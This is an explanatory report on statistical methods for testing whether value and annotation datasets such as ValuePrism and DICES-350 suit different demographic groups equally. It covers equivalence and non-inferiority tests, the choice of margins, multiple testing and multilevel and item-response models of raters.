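When almost everyone answers yes to a question, large groups can't differ much. If two equally large groups approve 97% of items on average, the gap between them can be at most six percentage points, with one group at 100% and the other at 94%. At an average of 81%, the gap could reach 38 points. A smaller group could differ more. With average approval at 97%, a group that made up a tenth of the pool could approve only 70% of items if everyone else approved all of them. Sorensen and colleagues don't break down the MTurk results by group, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

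A large gap is unlikely in any case, because the question is worded to have people look past their own values. Sorensen and colleagues expected much less variation for this reason. Two people who disagree about whether the pirates' cause is just can still agree that somebody might think it is.

People don't always set their own values aside, though. Epstein and colleagues asked raters how strongly each post on X expressed 19 values, such as tradition, humility and hedonism. Although the question was about the post and the raters had some training in what the values meant, the correlation between two raters' rankings of the values in a post averaged only 0.201 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure understates agreement, because most values score zero on most posts and small changes reshuffle the ranks. For eight of the 19 values, how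 strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. The ValuePrism workers may also have projected their values, but 97% of their ratings were the same, which left little variation that could reveal it.

### The gap between the two ValuePrism studies

The MTurk results look much more favourable than those from the CloudResearch annotators, who gave their own views. The CloudResearch agreement rate of 81% is a share of individual answers, so it is best compared with the 97% of individual ratings on MTurk, which is 16 points higher. Their missing-perspective rate was 30%, more than 80 times the rate of additions on MTurk.

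Sorensen and colleagues were not surprised, because people can find a value reasonable without sharing it. That probably explains much of the gap, but the two studies used different annotator pools as well as different questions, so they can't show how much is due to the wording. The CloudResearch annotators, whom the team recruited for their diversity, might have called fewer items reasonable than the MTurk workers did.

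The request for additions changed too. On MTurk, it was an optional box for values, rights or duties at the end of a list of quality judgements. In the CloudResearch survey, it had its own screen and was broader, covering any "opinions or perspectives". Workers paid by the task also have a reason to skip optional boxes, since typing takes time they could spend on the next task.

An experiment could separate these causes fairly cheaply. Researchers would recruit one diverse pool and randomly assign each person to the reasonableness question or the agreement question. If those asked the reasonableness question approved about 97% of the items, wording would account for nearly all of the gap. If they approved only 88%, the pool's make-up would matter as well.

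### What a missing-perspective rate leaves out

Sorensen and colleagues recorded only whether each typed answer had content, not what people had written. Suppose that, for the ValuePrism situation of allowing cats to kill mice, 30% of younger annotators write that the mice suffer and 30% of older annotators write that mice spoil stored food. A difference test would find nothing because both groups have the same missing-perspective rate, even though the younger group's reason counts against allowing it and the older group's counts in favor.

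The rate is also the same whether 30 people all find the same item missing or each find a different one missing. A developer can fix a shared omission, such as the suffering of the mice, by adding one item, but 30 different omissions are a bigger problem for the dataset.

Some people who left the box for missing perspectives blank may have been tired or uncomfortable writing in English, rather than satisfied with the list. A group whose members write less could therefore seem better represented than it is. This effect was probably not large for education in ValuePrism, where the rate of reported missing perspectives did not rise steadily with schooling (p = .972).

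A better method would be to keep the answers and have coders sort them by the value each answer names, without knowing who wrote it. A list of the values each group found missing would be far more useful to a pluralist than a percentage.

### Asking people to answer for another group

In 2023 Weerasooriya and colleagues introduced vicarious annotation, in which people predict how members of another group would answer. If one group could do this well, researchers could recruit fewer people from the other. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) tested the idea on 2,338 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Democrats, Republicans and Independents had said whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend people with other political leanings.

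Pandita and colleagues compared the predictions with the target group's own answers. On one of their measures, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On this measure, Independents predicted Democrats' answers better than Republicans did (0.183 against 0.140) and Republicans' answers better than Democrats did (0.163 against 0.127). Pandita and colleagues conclude that Independents "can effectively approximate the viewpoints" of both parties.

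These scores are too low to support that conclusion. When Independents gave their own reactions, their agreement with all the other raters was 0.178, almost the same as their score for predicting Democrats. The comparison is rough because the other raters include Republicans, but it suggests trying to imagine a Democrat's answer added little.

Agreement about another group can also come from a shared stereotype. Republicans agreed with one another slightly more about what would offend Democrats (0.164) than about what they themselves found offensive (0.139), although their predictions were not very accurate. One comment on a Fox video insulted Democrats over abortion and covid deaths, yet it offended a smaller share of the Democrats who rated it (66%) than of the Republicans (78%) or Independents (100%).

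Pandita and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. When they removed low-quality raters and repeated their analysis of personal reactions, seven significant results appeared and seven disappeared, about as many as they would expect from chance. They therefore advise against treating their p-values as ordinary tests of significance. They also warn that most people may not notice coded insults aimed at marginalised groups, so relying on Independents would probably be a mistake where such insults are likely. The same worry applies to value datasets, because people outside a small religious community may not know which of its duties a list has left out, and asking them to guess won't help.

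### Asking people to reflect on their own position

Arzberger and colleagues first asked 30 Prolific workers to name parts of their social identity and think about how these affect them. The workers then rated the fairness of short texts. For each rating, they said which parts of their background had mattered, highlighted the words that had influenced them and explained their reasoning. Arzberger and colleagues call this reflexive annotating. They interviewed five of the workers afterwards.

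Workers considered different parts of their identity relevant to different texts. This is a problem for datasets that attach the same demographic record to everything a person rates. A woman's gender may shape how she reads a text about maternity leave but not how she reads one about rent. Some workers drew on their own experience, while others tried to imagine how a text would affect someone else, and many said they were unsure. Arzberger and colleagues also report that reflection slowed workers down, made them more aware of the limits of their knowledge and prompted some to change their views. Some found it emotionally difficult because it required them to expose personal matters.

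All 30 workers went through the reflection, so the study can't show how they would have rated the texts without it. Workers can also be wrong about the reasons for their own judgements. A worker may cite her gender because the form has just prompted her to think about it. If reflection changes her view, the label records a considered judgement, which may differ from her everyday reaction to the same text.

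Still, a question of this kind would have helped explain the most puzzling result in the ValuePrism study, because the 35 bisexual annotators could have said whether their orientation had anything to do with the perspectives they found missing. Asking it for all 31,000 judgements would be impractical, since Arzberger and colleagues' workers took 32 minutes on average to complete two rounds of labelling. Researchers could instead ask it only about items on which groups' answers differ in a first survey.

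## Testing the claim that groups agree equally

Researchers usually test the claim that a dataset is equally acceptable to two groups with methods designed to detect differences. A nonsignificant result may mean that the groups find it about equally acceptable, or that the study had too few people to detect a difference. An equivalence test removes this ambiguity by requiring evidence that any gap is small. The ValuePrism paper doesn't report a number needed to determine whether its data pass such a test for Black and white annotators.

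### What t-tests and analyses of variance compare

A t-test compares two averages. To compare Black and white annotators, researchers could compute each person's agreement rate, average the rates within each group, and divide the gap between the averages by its standard error:

*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / SE

In samples of a hundred or more, a *t* beyond about ±1.96 gives a p-value below .05. A larger gap between the groups makes *t* larger. *t* also grows when members of the same group answer more alike or when the study includes more people, because both reduce the standard error.

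An analysis of variance (ANOVA) extends the comparison to three or more groups. Researchers measure how far the group averages lie from the overall average, then how far individuals lie from the average of their own group, and divide the first by the second:

*F* = [Σ *n*ⱼ(*x̄*ⱼ − *x̄*)² / (*k* − 1)] / [Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ⱼ₍ᵢ₎)² / (*N* − *k*)]

Here *k* is the number of groups, *N* the number of people, *n*ⱼ the size of group *j*, *x̄*ⱼ its average and *x̄*ⱼ₍ᵢ₎ the average of person *i*'s own group. If the groups don't differ, *F* should be close to 1, since some variation between group averages arises by chance. A significantly larger *F* means that at least one group's average differs from another's, but further tests are needed to find which.

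Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, used ANOVA to compare people who had labelled Wikipedia comments as toxic, aggressive or personally attacking. They gave each annotator two scores: the share of comments the majority flagged that the annotator also flagged, and the share of the remaining comments that the annotator also left unflagged. They tested the null hypothesis that a demographic category had no effect on these scores, and could reject it in most tests for gender, age and first language but in none for education.

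In the toxicity data, annotators without a bachelor's degree called 15.2% of comments toxic, compared with 12.6% for those with one. The gap between older and younger annotators was also 2.6 percentage points, yet the ANOVA results were highly significant for age and not for education. Comparing percentages doesn't measure quite the same thing as the ANOVA, which included all four demographic categories at once, so part of the education gap may have been due to something else, such as first language. Still, someone who read only the ANOVA results might wrongly conclude that education made no difference.

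### Why a small study can look like equality

The power of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses a handy rule: a study has 80% power to detect a difference of 2.8 standard errors. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the .05 level, and 0.84, for the 80%.)

White annotators in the ValuePrism study agreed with 80.5% of the items, with a reported standard error of 3.1 points, and Black annotators agreed with 81.7%, with a standard error of 3.6. The standard error of the difference is √(3.1² + 3.6²), or about 4.75 points. If the reported standard errors are right, the study had 80% power only for gaps of about 13 points or more. If Black annotators had rejected one in ten of the items that white annotators accepted, the t-test would probably not have detected the difference.

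A difference near zero doesn't establish equivalence if the estimate is imprecise. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) reports two comparisons between AI-assisted and human-written news on 1-to-5 scales. Readers' willingness to read such news in future differed by 0.010 points (standard error 0.124), and their credibility ratings differed by 0.014 points (standard error 0.060). Neither difference was significant. The researchers had decided to treat differences under 0.20 points as negligible, and by that standard only the credibility ratings were equivalent. The difference in willingness to read was slightly smaller, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a true difference of more than 0.20 points.

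### How an equivalence test works

Researchers first choose a margin, Δ, the smallest gap that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference, *d*, is at least that large in one direction or the other:

H₀: |*d*| ≥ Δ  H₁: |*d*| < Δ

The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test checks whether the difference is above −Δ and the other whether it is below +Δ. If *d̂* is the observed difference, the groups count as equivalent at the .05 level when both of these hold:

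(*d̂* + Δ) / SE > 1.645  and  (*d̂* − Δ) / SE < −1.645

An easier way to get the same answer is to compute the 90% confidence interval, *d̂* ± 1.645 × SE, and accept equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate. The true difference can't be above +Δ and below −Δ at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring the groups equivalent stays at 5% or less.

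A small or noisy study fails this test because its interval is too wide. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in the burden of proof.

A difference between groups can be statistically significant and still small enough for the groups to count as equivalent. In a survey of many thousands of people, a one-point gap might be clearly real but well within a five-point margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) comes close to this result in a comparison of listeners' ratings of two AI models on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so one model was probably slightly better, but the whole interval lay inside a margin of 0.25.

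### ValuePrism's averages under an equivalence test

Sorensen and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but a reader can approximate one from their published averages. The averages for Black and white annotators differ by 1.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −6.6 to 9.0. If equivalence means a difference of less than five points in either direction, the data don't show it, because the interval extends past both limits. Identical averages would not have shown it either, because the interval would still have reached 7.8 points in each direction.

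However, the printed errors are almost certainly too large, because their formula is meant for one yes-or-no answer per person. In effect, it assumes that each annotator accepted either all of the items or none. Individual agreement rates would then have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 40 points, and rates with the same average could not vary much more than that.

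The paper doesn't give the actual standard deviation. If we assume it is 15 points, the standard error of the difference between Black and white annotators falls from 4.75 to 1.8 points. The interval then runs from −1.8 to 4.2, and the groups pass the test. They would pass with any standard deviation below about 19 points.

The table applies both calculations to six pairs of groups. Sorensen and colleagues report the averages, and the other figures were calculated for this report.

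| Comparison of agreement rates | Difference (points) | 90% interval with printed errors | 90% interval if people vary by 15 points | Within 5 points on the second calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | +1.2 | −6.6 to 9.0 | −1.8 to 4.2 | Yes |
| Asian minus white | +2.1 | −7.4 to 11.6 | −1.6 to 5.8 | No |
| Hispanic minus white | −3.7 | −16.9 to 9.5 | −8.3 to 0.9 | No |
| Women minus men | +0.9 | −5.0 to 6.8 | −1.4 to 3.2 | Yes |
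| Bisexual minus straight | +1.2 | −10.0 to 12.4 | −3.2 to 5.6 | No |
| Conservative minus liberal | −2.6 | −14.3 to 9.1 | −7.0 to 1.8 | No |

No pair passes the test with the printed errors, and only the pairs with the largest groups pass with the smaller errors. Bisexual and straight annotators differ by 1.2 points, the same as Black and white annotators, but with only 35 bisexual annotators, the interval is too wide to fit inside the margin.

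The raw data could settle the question for Black and white annotators but probably not for Hispanic ones. The observed gap for Hispanic annotators is 3.7 points, only 1.3 points below the margin, so the test would show equivalence only if people's agreement rates had a standard deviation of about four points or less. Chance alone would produce more variation than that among people who each answered 50 questions. Showing equivalence would require a larger sample, which might reveal a real difference instead.

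One of the published p-values also suggests that the true errors are smaller than the printed ones. The agreement rates of men and everyone else differed by about one point. The printed errors imply a p-value of about .8 for that gap, but Sorensen and colleagues report .117, which requires a standard error of about 0.6 points instead of 3.6. Perhaps agreement rates hardly varied from person to person, or perhaps the researchers tested the answers as though each came from a different person. Testing them that way would make the error too small, because 50 answers from one woman are much weaker evidence about women than one answer from each of 50 women.

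A proper analysis would need more than each annotator's average. Annotators judged different items, so one group may have received easier ones, and the 683 items are a sample from ValuePrism. A multilevel model could account for both problems by separating variation between items, annotators and groups.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* also describes the opposite of an equivalence test, a minimum-effect test, which checks whether a difference is larger than the margin. The gap in reports of missing perspectives between bisexual and straight annotators would pass, because even with the printed errors its 90% interval runs from about 13 to 42 points. Nobody planned to test this gap, so a new sample would still have to confirm it, but the two groups can't reasonably be called equivalent on that question.

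### When only one direction matters

A non-inferiority test is the one-sided version of an equivalence test. Suppose a developer worries that ValuePrism suits white annotators better than Black ones. She wouldn't mind if Black annotators agreed more often, so she needs to rule out only a shortfall of Δ or more. If *d* is the Black rate minus the white rate, the hypotheses are:

H₀: *d* ≤ −Δ  H₁: *d* > −Δ

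The Black rate counts as non-inferior if the lower end of the 90% interval is above −Δ, where Δ is the margin. With a margin of five points, the test fails using the printed errors, which give a lower end of −6.6, but passes using a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives −1.8. For missing perspectives, a higher rate is worse, so the test would use the upper end of the interval.

This is a natural test of the worry that GPT-4 had written down the majority's values. It doesn't support the broader claim that the dataset is equally acceptable to everyone, because a dataset would also pass if Black annotators accepted it far more often than white annotators did.

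A non-inferiority test also needs fewer people than an equivalence test. If two groups have identical true agreement rates, the standard deviation across people is 15 points and the margin is five points, an 80% chance of success takes about 110 people per group for non-inferiority and about 155 for equivalence. If the true rates are two points apart, the equivalence test needs about 310 per group, because the true difference is only three points from the margin. With the 40-point standard deviation implied by ValuePrism's printed errors, the equivalence test would need about 1,100 people per group even if the true rates were identical.

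Because the one-sided test is easier to pass, researchers have to choose the direction before they see the results. Otherwise they could look at which group scored higher and then test only whether that group fell short.

### Who should set the margin

With a standard deviation of 15 points, Black and white annotators are equivalent at a margin of five points but not at three. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends choosing the margin before seeing the data and justifying it on practical, clinical or economic grounds.

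Researchers often set the margin with a rule of thumb based on how much scores vary, but these rules differ. The audio study mentions a common margin of half a standard deviation but uses a stricter one. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses three points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If ValuePrism's annotator scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the first rule gives a margin of 7.5 points and the second gives three. With the same data, Black and white annotators would pass the test under the first rule and fail it under the second. The translation study sensibly also reports results for margins of five and seven points, for readers who prefer a looser standard.

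He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, propose basing the margin on how much people differ from one another. They wanted to know whether a language model could replace a human annotator without noticeably changing how well a group agrees. Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They computed alpha for two separate groups of people who had labelled the same items, and set the margin as a fraction of the gap:

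Δ = (α₁ − α₂) × fraction

The fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, controls how strict the test is. The approach is appealing because it requires no more of the model than people already accept from one another. But in the researchers' own results the margin was unstable. For political statements that people had rated for truthfulness, it averaged 0.034 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.030. The model failed even though replacing a person with it barely changed alpha, from 0.098 to 0.100. Random labels came close to passing because they lowered alpha only to 0.090. Replacing one person out of 43 has little effect on the group's agreement, whatever labels the replacement gives.

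The p-values have a further problem. He and colleagues resampled their items hundreds of times and used the number of resampled scores as the sample size in their formula. On a second dataset, of film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose. The researchers interpret this as greater stability, but extra resampling adds no new human judgements, so it shouldn't make the evidence stronger.

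Human variability is also an awkward standard for comparing human groups. Researchers could split the white annotators at random into two halves and use the gap between them as the margin for comparing Black and white annotators. With 84 people in each half and a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical gap would be about 1.8 points. With ten times as many people, it would be about 0.6 points, so a larger study would face a stricter test just because of its size. Setting the margin as a fraction of the standard deviation avoids this problem, since the standard deviation doesn't shrink as the sample grows. However, this gives the widest margins on the questions where people disagree most, which are often the ones a value dataset most needs checked.

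It makes more sense to judge the gap by its consequences. If the surveyed items are typical of the roughly 218,000 in ValuePrism, a five-point gap means that an average member of one group would reject about 11,000 more items than an average member of the other, or roughly one more for every three situations. A developer who uses the dataset to suggest considerations might tolerate that, but one who trains a model to decide what counts as harmful should tolerate less.

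The dataset's developer shouldn't choose the margin alone, because a wide one makes the dataset look better. People from the groups that a mistake would harm are better placed to judge how large a gap is tolerable, so the developer could agree on a margin with advocacy groups and publish it before collecting any data. If they can't agree, the developer can report the whole interval and let readers apply their own margins.

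For finished studies, an honest option is to report the largest gap that the data don't rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calls such figures exclusion bounds and distinguishes them from declarations of equivalence, because nobody chose them in advance as the smallest gap that matters. Based on ValuePrism's printed errors, the bound for Black and white annotators is nine points. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) uses e-values, an alternative to p-values as a measure of evidence, to build a test that would let researchers choose a margin after seeing the data. Such a test could prevent a false statistical conclusion, but a developer could still pick a margin too wide to be useful.

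### Many tests and pooled groups

Two of Sorensen and colleagues' 32 tests gave p-values below .05. If the tests were independent, two or more such results would turn up about 48% of the time by chance alone, so they are weak evidence of a difference. (The tests weren't independent, since many used the same answers, so 48% is only a rough guide.)

The Bonferroni correction, which lowered the significance threshold to about .0016, makes sense for claiming that groups differ, but it also makes a finding of no difference easier to get. At the lower threshold, a study has 80% power only for gaps of at least about 4.0 standard errors, up from 2.8. Given the reported standard errors, the gap between Black and white annotators would have to be about 19 points, instead of 13, to be detected with that power. Detecting a 13-point gap with the same power would take about twice as many annotators.

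A team could make its dataset look fairer by adding irrelevant tests. If Sorensen and colleagues had also compared annotators by star sign, handedness and other irrelevant traits, for 64 tests in total, the significance threshold would have halved again. There is no sign that they did this, and they reported both uncorrected p-values. But a reader who sees "no significant differences after correction" needs to know how many tests the correction covered.

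Equivalence tests don't have this loophole. A team that claims all groups are equivalent has to pass a test for every group, so each extra group is another chance to fail. The claim needs no Bonferroni correction, because if one group truly differs by more than the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, and the chance that every group passes is no higher.

Sorensen and colleagues pooled all non-white annotators in their t-test for race, which can hide differences between groups no matter how many people take part. For example, if white annotators accept 80% of the items and two other groups of equal size accept 90% and 70%, the pooled groups also average 80%, so the t-test compares two equal averages.

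A small group can also reject much of a dataset without changing the pooled average much, because it has little weight in that average. Hispanic annotators, for example, made up only 14% of ValuePrism's non-white annotators, so their agreement rate would have had to fall by about 36 points to lower the non-white average by five points.

ANOVA avoids the cancellation because it squares each group's distance from the overall average, so gaps above and below add up. But it combines all the groups in one result, which can hide a gap in one small group when many other groups don't differ.

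Running an equivalence test for each group separately is better, but the choice of comparison still matters. Two groups can each be within five points of white annotators and still be almost ten points apart. On the observed averages, Asian and Hispanic annotators are each within five points of white annotators but 5.8 points from each other. Showing that all groups agree equally therefore requires comparing every pair. Using white annotators as the only reference also treats their judgements as the standard others have to match.

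### Separate tests for each group in DICES-350

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, show what testing groups separately can reveal. Like He and colleagues, they wanted to know when a language model can stand in for a human annotator. Their AltRA-Test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the data rule out a loss of agreement larger than the margin. With three labels per item, the margin is a tenth of the human disagreement:

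Δ = 0.1 × (1 − α)

They applied the test to up to 300 conversations from DICES-350, a version of DICES in which 123 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Alpha for the whole pool was only 0.20, so the margin was about 0.08. Four language models passed: Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna.

Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. The researchers conclude that separate tests expose "a misalignment with a specific group" that pooling had averaged out.

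That conclusion is too strong, because failing a non-inferiority test doesn't show inferiority, just as failing to find a difference doesn't show equality. The models missed the cutoff only slightly in every case. The margin was also strictest for the Latinx group, because its members agreed with one another most. Their alpha of 0.25 gives a margin of 0.075, compared with 0.086 for white annotators, whose alpha was 0.14. And a model has more chances to fail in 13 tests than in one, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. The results are a good reason to collect more Latinx ratings, but they don't show that these models misjudge what Latinx people find unsafe.

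They also tried an equivalence version of the test, which a model fails if it makes the panel agree either too much or too little. This is useful when the aim is to preserve the variety of human judgement. To see how much data this version needs, they simulated annotators and models with known error rates. When the model was exactly as error-prone as the people, it passed 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. In the non-inferiority version, models passed 88% of the time with only 100 items. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the 88% is for models that were better than the people and so had more room before the margin, and the equivalence version used a slightly wider margin. Even so, a truly equivalent model failed almost half the time with 300 items, so failing the equivalence test on a small dataset is very weak evidence that a model isn't equivalent.

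Researchers who compare groups of people also need a margin, enough data for each group, and an equivalence test if they want to claim equality. Omar and colleagues warn that a margin that grows with disagreement can become too loose. In their simulations, random labels began to pass the test once alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend it only when alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha could easily fall below 0.2 when annotators judge contested moral claims.

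Omar and colleagues accept slightly worse agreement because a language model is much cheaper than a person. A developer saves no comparable amount when a dataset suits Black annotators slightly less well than white ones, so the case for a generous margin is weaker.

The measure also has to change. Krippendorff's alpha within a group measures how much its members agree with one another, so two groups can have the same alpha while giving opposite answers. If one group unanimously accepted half of the items and rejected the rest, and another group did the reverse, alpha would be 1 in both. Both groups would also have accepted 50% of the items, so an equivalence test on their overall acceptance rates would pass.

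## Disagreement that average scores hide

Suppose 90% of one group accept item A and 70% accept item B, while 70% of another group accept item A and 90% accept item B. Both groups average 80%, so with enough people they would pass an equivalence test on their averages, even though they differ by 20 percentage points on each item. A gap that changes in size or direction from item to item is a group-by-item difference. It matters because a model learns from individual items. A developer who treats item A as settled teaches the model a claim that 30% of the second group reject, compared with 10% of the first.

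### Claims that divided liberals and conservatives

The ValuePrism survey contains much larger gaps. For the situation of aiding a fugitive with food or shelter in Pennsylvania in 1851, when federal law required people to return those who had escaped slavery, GPT-4 generated the claim that the duty to protect life extends even to a fugitive. Sixteen of 17 liberals agreed, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives. Sorensen and colleagues list this claim among the six that divided the two sides most. Across all the claims they judged, liberals agreed 82.6% of the time and conservatives 80.0%.

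| Situation | GPT-4's claim | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributing rich people's land to poor people | It may lead to more efficient land use | 11 of 14 (79%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Aiding a fugitive in 1851 Pennsylvania | The duty to protect life includes giving a fugitive food and shelter | 16 of 17 (94%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia | It infringes the right to life if the weapons kill innocent civilians | 19 of 19 (100%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
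| Giving people things for free | It may undermine personal responsibility | 4 of 16 (25%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Hugging someone | Social norms may call for it | 13 of 22 (59%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| Scolding your saintly father at your nephew's wedding | Sharing feelings openly can be valuable | 23 of 29 (79%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The gaps in the table average 49 points. Each side agrees more than the other with three of the six claims, so the gaps largely cancel out, and the two sides' average agreement across all six differs by only 7 points.

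The paper doesn't specify whether these counts include people who merely leaned liberal or conservative. They probably do, since about 45 people judged each item, and without the leaners only about ten of them would be liberal and four conservative. Including the leaners hardly changes the overall rates, to 82.2% and 79.9%.

Sorensen and colleagues picked these six claims out of 683, so some of the gaps could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about .0024 for the fugitive claim. Among 683 claims, one or two results that extreme would be expected even if politics made no difference, so this is not the strong evidence it would be if the researchers had chosen the claim in advance. The evidence for some of the other gaps is weaker. Only three conservatives judged the land claim, and the p-value for the wedding claim is about .56.

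A permutation test could show whether the survey contains more gaps than chance would produce. Researchers would first measure item-level disagreement, for example with the average squared gap between liberals and conservatives after subtracting the overall gap. They would then shuffle the political labels among the annotators, compute the measure again, and repeat this thousands of times. If 12 of 10,000 shuffles gave a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be about .0012. Each person's answers have to stay together during the shuffle, because someone who says yes to everything affects about 50 judgements at once.

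To test the fugitive claim itself, researchers could record the largest gap among all 683 claims in each shuffle and compare the claim's real gap with those maximums. This corrects for picking the claim from a long list. They would first need to divide every gap by its standard error, because otherwise most of the maximums would come from claims that only three conservatives judged. All of this requires the original survey answers.

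### Multilevel models with a group-by-item term

A multilevel model estimates the average gap and the item-level gaps together. For liberals and conservatives it could take this form:

*y*ᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁*G*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*G*ᵢ + εᵢⱼ

- *y*ᵢⱼ is rater *i*'s answer to item *j*, and *G*ᵢ is 0 for a liberal and 1 for a conservative.
- β₀ is the average agreement among liberals, and β₁ is how far the conservative average lies above or below it.
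- *u*ᵢ is rater *i*'s general tendency to agree more or less than others in the same group.
- *v*ⱼ is how much more or less agreement item *j* attracts among liberals than the average item does.
- *w*ⱼ is how far the gap between the groups on item *j* departs from the average gap. This is the group-by-item term.
- εᵢⱼ is whatever remains.

In the example with two items, let *G* be 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. Then β₀ is 80 points and β₁ is zero. The *v* terms are +10 and −10, and the *w* terms are −20 and +20. A test of β₁ alone would find nothing. The standard deviation of the *w* terms measures how much the gap varies between items, and groups that agree equally on every item have a value of zero for both this and β₁. (For yes-or-no answers researchers normally use a logistic version, which models the odds of a yes.)

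The model also pulls extreme results from small samples towards the average gap. The observed gap on the fugitive claim is 53 points, with a standard error of about 16. If true gaps typically vary by 10 points from item to item, the model would estimate the gap on this claim at only about 16 points. If true gaps vary more than that, the estimate would be closer to 53.

Estimating a separate *w* for every item takes a lot of data and computing power. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found it infeasible for four datasets of harmful language. They instead tested whether gaps between groups change with measurable features of a text, such as the number of slurs. This approach pools data across items with the same feature.

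In both datasets that were analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. In a dataset of Reddit comments, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of social media comments, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while the pattern was reversed among liberals. An analysis of age alone would have averaged these two patterns together.

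Effects like these do not always replicate. When Maurer and colleagues split D3's raters into two random halves and analysed each separately, only about half of the effects appeared in both. They also found an apparent effect of being Hindu that they attribute to sampling. By chance, comments full of slang and misspellings went to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

### Comparing agreement within and across groups

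Another approach asks whether members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divide agreement within the group by agreement between the group and everyone else:

Group Association Index = *C*ᵢₙ / *C*ₐ꜀ᵣₒₛₛ

A value of 1 means the group label makes no difference to agreement. A value above 1 means members share a perspective that outsiders don't. A value below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than with one another, which suggests that something other than the group label divides the raters.

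In the two-item example, two people from the same group give the same answer 70% of the time on average, and two people from different groups do so 66% of the time. The index is 0.70/0.66, or about 1.06, so it reflects a difference that the averages don't show.

The result depends heavily on how researchers measure agreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues use three pairs of measures, one of which compares each group's most popular answers. In the example, the most popular answer in both groups is to accept both items, so this comparison would show no difference. Another pair corrects for chance agreement, using Krippendorff's alpha within groups and a matching measure across them. In the same example these are about 0.06 and −0.06, and dividing the first by the second gives a meaningless index of −1. Even when both figures are positive, the ratio becomes unstable as they approach zero. Scores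 of 0.20 within a group and 0.17 across groups give a ratio of 1.18, whereas 0.10 and 0.07 give 1.43, although the difference is 0.03 both times.

To check whether an index could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the raters' demographic profiles, much as in the permutation test above. They report results both without correction and with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than a Bonferroni correction and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

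A developer can use the index to decide which groups to look at, but not to identify the items on which they differ. The index also compares each group with everyone else combined, which can hide differences, as it can in the ValuePrism t-tests.

### Item response models of raters

The Rasch model, the simplest of the item response models psychologists developed for tests, predicts the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies it to people who label hate speech. Since there is no agreed correct answer, "ability" here means a person's tendency to call things hateful. The study fits a separate model to the texts that mention each of eight social groups, so every participant has eight scores. A single score would hide cases where someone is quick to see hatred of one group and slow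 to see hatred of another.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has 50,070 comments, 11,143 annotators and ten survey questions about each comment, according to *Rating the Raters* (2026). The questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it supports genocide. As *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) explains, the corpus's makers fitted a model that estimates the severity of each comment, the difficulty of each question and the leniency of each rater together. A simplified version for yes-or-no answers, with an extra term for group differences, is:

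log [*P*(yes) / *P*(no)] = *s*ⱼ − *d*ₖ − *r*ᵢ + γ

Here *s*ⱼ is the severity of comment *j*, *d*ₖ is how hard it is to say yes to question *k*, and *r*ᵢ is the leniency of rater *i*. The last term, γ, applies only when a comment targets the rater's own group. If γ is zero, raters judge attacks on their own group the same way they judge attacks on other groups. If it is 0.5, a rater who would otherwise have a 50% chance of saying yes has a 62% chance.

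Researchers call such a shift differential rater functioning. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested for it in this corpus and found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted their own racial identity. Comparing Black and white annotators' average ratings could miss this pattern, because each group would be stricter on some comments and more lenient on others.

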